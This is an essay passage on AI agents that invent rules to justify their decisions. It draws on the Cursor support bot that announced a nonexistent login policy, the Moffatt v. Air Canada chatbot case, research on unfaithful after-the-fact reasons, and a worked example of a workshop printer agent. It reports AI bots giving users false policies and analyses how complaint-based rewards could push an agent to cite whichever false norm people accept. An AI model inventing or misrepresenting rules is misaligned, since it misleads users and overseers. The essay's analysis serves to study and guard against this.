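In April 2025, users of Anysphere's coding assistant, Cursor, found that switching between devices logged them out. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that an email signed "Sam" called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy when users asked customer support about them. According to eWeek, the email described the limit of one device per subscription as a "core security feature". Sam was an AI bot, and Cursor had no such policy.

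The company was in fact investigating a bug, which would have explained the logouts without justifying them. The invented security policy offered a justification, and this was worse for customers than the truth because they could expect the company to fix a bug but not to undo a policy it had chosen. dev.ua reports that users took the email as official confirmation of a change and that several publicly cancelled their subscriptions. Three hours after the original post, a Cursor representative denied on Reddit that the policy existed.

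The bot was explaining logouts it hadn't caused. The workshop agent could do the same if Jonas asked why the printer stopped overnight. If its records don't contain the cause, a model may still give a rule against overnight printing as the reason.

An invented norm can also be a permission. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. Its reply indicated that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline's bereavement travel page ruled out claims after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for a partial refund, which the airline refused.

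The Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia, decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for all the information there, and that customers didn't have to check one part of the site against another.

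The airline had to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal compensated Moffatt for relying on a false statement, without finding that the 90-day rule existed. But the damages were the difference between the price of the two tickets and the reduced fare, so Moffatt ended up in roughly the same position as if the rule had been real. If the workshop agent invents a permission and someone buys expensive filament because of it, the manager may face a similar choice between honouring the permission and compensating the buyer.

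The decision has limited weight. Hedley (2024), in a message to a legal mailing list titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis of the problem. The case shows how one tribunal assigned responsibility for a rule that a chatbot got wrong, but it is not evidence about language models in particular, because Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of program its chatbot was.

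### A reason that came after the decision

A stated reason is faithful if it describes what produced the decision. In Kasenberg and colleagues' program, the same calculation chooses the plan and produces the reason given for it. When a language model is asked why it made a decision, it generates more text, and nothing guarantees that this text matches what led to the decision.

Suppose the agent's software crashes at 10:00 and loses Jonas's request. At 10:05 he asks why his print hasn't started, and the model generates the norm that long jobs wait while others queue. If the agent had started the job instead, one of the people waiting might have asked why, and the same model could have generated "first come, first served". Both norms are plausible, but neither influenced what the agent did.

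A designer can test whether the agent's stated reason is faithful by repeating the decision with one fact changed. If the agent cited the queue but still refuses the same 30-hour job when nobody is waiting, the queue was not the reason, or not the only one. The designer can also change a fact that the agent didn't mention, such as the name on the request. If the agent holds Jonas's job but starts an identical one for the manager's brother, its stated reason left something out. Each version needs several runs because a model's answers can vary between runs.

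Passing one such test doesn't prove that the stated reason is complete, because an unmentioned fact may also matter. The test also takes time, so the manager would run it on a sample of decisions rather than while Jonas waits at the counter.

Cursor's bot is a clear example of an unfaithful reason, but one incident can't show how often this happens. An agent can also break a norm and then quote it correctly. For example, a NormAct planner could have received the right norm about the bedroom, entered anyway, and then cited the norm. An agent may also behave well for reasons other than the one it gives. In both cases, we can't tell from the quality of the norm whether the agent followed it.

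A log can show whether the model produced a norm before or after the decision it is offered to justify. If the agent logged a refusal at 10:00 and the model produced the norm at 10:05, the norm cannot have caused the refusal. A norm produced before the refusal might have caused it, but the log alone doesn't show that the agent used it.

A reason the agent finds after the fact may still be a good one. After the crash, the agent could tell Jonas that it lost his request, has now found three people waiting, and proposes to run their jobs first. He would then know why nothing happened at 10:00 and why the agent still isn't starting his print.

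### When listeners adopt the norm

*I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (Starr, Malle and Williams, 2021) cites evidence that talking robots are persuasive and can influence people's social and moral norms. It adds that this may change both what people do and what they condone or sanction in others, so one robot's influence can spread well beyond the people it talks to.

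In the workshop, the norm's spread could produce false evidence for it. Suppose the agent tells Jonas that the rules forbid long jobs while others wait, and the next week Jonas scolds Priya for starting one. If the agent identifies norms from complaints, it counts his complaint as support for the norm. After several more complaints, the record appears to show an established custom, although it all began with one sentence from a language model. The algorithms for norm identification can't detect this unless the agent has also logged its own statements and discounts complaints that follow from them.

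The experiment by Starr and colleagues offers some reassurance, because it suggests that people are wary of a robot's moral advice. They recruited 555 people to read about a runaway mine train that would kill four miners unless a repairman diverted it, in which case it would kill one. A human or a robot assistant advised him. Participants rated how much blame the assistant deserved, from 0 to 10, and how far they trusted it, from 0 to 7:

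| | Human adviser | Robot adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Blame for advising him to divert the train | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| Blame for advising him not to | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| Moral trust (how ethical and sincere the adviser seemed) | 4.5 | 3.7 |

These figures exclude the 39% of participants in the robot groups who rejected the idea that a robot can deserve blame. The experiment measured what people thought of the adviser but did not measure whether the advice changed their own view of the dilemma.

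Even if Jonas distrusts the agent's moral judgement, when the agent tells him that the rules forbid long jobs, he thinks he is being asked to trust the manager, who he assumes made the rule. His wariness of the agent therefore protects him less the more the agent hides its own part in a norm.

### Why acceptable reasons pay

An agent that gives good reasons for breaking a norm may avoid a sanction. *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms* (Agrawal, Ajmeri and Singh, 2022) simulates agents that do this. Each agent decides whether its owner's phone should ring. The agents are "genetic" because they create new norms by combining and altering old ones, and keep those that bring good results.

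Suppose Alice gets an urgent call from a relative during a meeting. Her agent lets the phone ring and cites two norms, that phones should ring for urgent calls and that they should ring for family. Charlie's agent shares only the norm about urgent calls. It weighs that norm against the norm that phones stay silent in meetings, and if it gives urgency more weight, it doesn't sanction Alice.

Agrawal and colleagues compared agents that explained themselves in this way with otherwise similar agents that didn't. They ran each simulation eight times and measured the share of actions that the agents affected by them perceived as complying with the norms:

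| How agents weigh payoffs | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| their own and others' equally | 56% | 89% |
| only their own | 49% | 68% |
| only others' | 70% | 77% |
| a mixture of these types | 58% | 78% |

When agents gave everyone's payoff equal weight, those without explanations arrived at cautious norms, such as letting the phone ring for urgent calls and for people they knew. With explanations, the very permissive norm of always letting the phone ring took over.

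The selfish agents arrived at the same norms with or without explanations. They let the phone ring for urgent calls and ignored casual calls from strangers. Yet explanations raised perceived compliance by 19 percentage points. Since the norms had not improved, most of this gain presumably came from a change in how others judged the calls.

Some of the benefit comes from how Agrawal and colleagues set the payoffs. A bystander in a meeting normally loses 1 point when a phone rings, but gains 1 point if their agent accepts the explanation. In a real meeting, a good excuse might make a ringing phone tolerable, but it is unlikely to make it pleasant.

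The agents in this model are honest by design. An explanation always consists of the norms that favoured the action, and the simulation doesn't include false ones. An agent that can generate norms has more options. Suppose each complaint lowers the workshop agent's reward, and any one norm it could cite has a 30% chance of satisfying Jonas. If it must cite the norm it acted on, its chance of avoiding a complaint is 30%. If it can choose among k norms, and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one would satisfy him is:

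1 − 0.7ᵏ

For five norms this is about 83%, and for ten about 97%. The agent also has to pick the right one, but a language model that has read Jonas's earlier messages may well be able to do this. Nobody has to intend any deception, because training that rewards an agent for receiving fewer complaints favours whichever replies people accept, whether or not they are true.

Invented reasons also make norms harder for other agents and newcomers to learn. If three annoyed people stay quiet because they were given a false reason, others have less evidence of a real norm.

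The manager could remove much of the incentive by leaving complaints out of the agent's reward. She could also let the agent justify its conduct only with norms that were in the base before the request arrived. If none of those norms covered the case, the agent would have to say so.

### Three answers for Jonas

On Wednesday at 10:00, the agent holds the 30-hour job and could give any of these replies:

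| Reply | What would make it true | How Jonas could challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| "The rules forbid it." | a norm in the base against such jobs | ask to see the norm |
| "People here seem to avoid it." | records of members who could have started long jobs in front of a queue and didn't | point to members who did start them |
| "No rule covers this, so I propose a limit." | a search of the norm base that found nothing | argue for a different limit, or none |

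The claim that the rules forbid the job is false, because none of the four norms settles the matter. It is also the reply most likely to end the conversation. If Jonas believes it, he will ask the manager for an exception, and she may be puzzled to hear of a rule she never made. If she is busy, she may grant or refuse the exception without questioning it, and so appear to confirm the rule.

The claim that people avoid long jobs only describes what they do, though it may be true, since the regulars do let short jobs go first. To justify holding the job, the agent also needs evidence that people object when someone does otherwise, or an independent reason for the custom. The agent should say how much it has seen, for example that members had 14 chances to start a long job in front of a queue and took 2 of them. If it has no such records and the model merely guessed what people in workshops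 do, saying "people here" is as misleading as saying "the rules".

The proposal is accurate, provided the agent has searched the norm base and knows of no custom. It is also the weakest reply, because Jonas can argue with it. It can still mislead him into thinking that nothing has been decided, when the agent is already applying the limit by holding his print before anyone has approved it. In a complete reply, the agent would tell Jonas that it is holding his job for now because three people are waiting, that it proposes the same for other long jobs, and that only the manager can make this a rule. If the agent has evidence of the regulars' custom, it should add that as a reason for the proposal.

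### Don't people do the same?

People also act first and find reasons later. According to the theory of appropriateness, they mostly act by completing patterns, so many of the norms they cite may not be why they acted. Someone who tells Jonas "we don't do that here" may be inventing the rule on the spot. It seems unfair to hold a machine to a standard of honesty that few people meet.

Judicial practice supports a related objection. A Swiss judge who fills a gap in the statute applies the new rule to parties who could not have known it in advance. Judges elsewhere sometimes make new law while claiming only to have found it in existing law. If courts may do this, it is hard to see why a workshop agent should not generate a rule about printing and act on it.

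The comparison with people is right about motives, but it leaves out how easily others can check what a person says. If a regular invents a rule, Jonas can ask the regular next to him. When the agent invents one, it can give the same reply to every member who asks. Members who compare answers may then take the agreement as confirmation, though every answer came from the agent. A regular who makes up rules also gets a reputation for it, while few members will ever know how often the agent has done so.

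The Moffatt decision shows how judges explain their results. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, names the statute that gives the tribunal its powers and the earlier case that sets out the test for negligent misrepresentation. He describes each side's argument, explains why he rejects most of the airline's, and signs the decision. A reader who disagrees can see where to object. If an agent announces that the rules forbid a print, nobody can see who made the rule or what it is based on.

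The objection does show that neither generating a norm nor acting on one provisionally is wrong in itself. The harm comes from misrepresenting the norm. An agent could easily meet a higher standard than most people do, because its software can record where each norm came from before the agent replies.

### Disclosure, the right to contest and a named person

Disclosure could mean telling people that they are dealing with a machine or that a machine made up the norm. After the Cursor incident, Cassie Kozyrkov, an AI adviser whom Goldman quotes, criticised the company for failing to tell users that Sam was a bot. But users would not have known from that alone that the policy was made up, because a support bot can also report real policies. Moffatt knowingly used a chatbot and still relied on its answer, and the Civil Resolution Tribunal found that reasonable.

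Jonas needs to know where the norm came from and whether anyone has adopted it. The agent could tell him both with a phrase such as "proposed by the agent today, not yet approved." Neither Kasenberg and colleagues nor Webb and colleagues tested how listeners respond to such information. Jonas might become more careful about repeating the norm, or he might ignore the label after seeing it ten times. The label would probably also cause more arguments at the printer, so a designer who is judged on complaints has a reason to leave it out.

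Disclosure is of little use if Jonas can't act on it. *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019), a companion paper, describes a version of the shopping robot whose user can change its norms in conversation. The user can add a prohibition by telling the robot that it "must not" do something, or remove one by telling it that it "may". The user can also ask the robot to suppose that a norm didn't exist. The robot then works out what it would have done and which rules it would have broken, and the user can make the change permanent with a further command.

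It would help the workshop if people could ask the agent what a change to the norm would do. Jonas could ask what would happen if prints for exhibitions were exempt, and the agent could reply that his job would start now and the other three would finish on Thursday evening instead of this afternoon. He and the people in the queue would then argue about the norm's actual consequences.

Jonas could, however, change the agent's norms permanently by telling it that it must start his job. New norms take priority over old ones in this design, so his instruction would override the existing norms. Kasenberg and colleagues recognise the danger and suggest letting only trusted users remove norms and making some moral norms impossible to remove. They demonstrate the system with sample conversations but report no user study, so whether people would notice a bad norm and challenge it successfully is untested.

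In the workshop, the trusted user would be the manager. The agent should give Jonas her name and a way to reach her, and ask her about the norm itself, because a related question may not reveal the mistake. On the day of the first booking, Moffatt phoned an Air Canada employee and asked how large the discount would be. There is no evidence that they discussed whether a traveller could claim it after the trip, so the call left the chatbot's mistake uncorrected. In the Cursor case, by contrast, the mistake came to light when someone from the company publicly answered a direct claim about the policy. Neither incident is a controlled test, but in both, someone at the company was able to settle the matter and only needed to be asked about the policy itself.

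The name of the body that enforces a norm must come from the norm base, not from the model. The model that wrote the rule about monopolising the printer also made up an equipment committee to enforce it, so Jonas has no real committee to appeal to.
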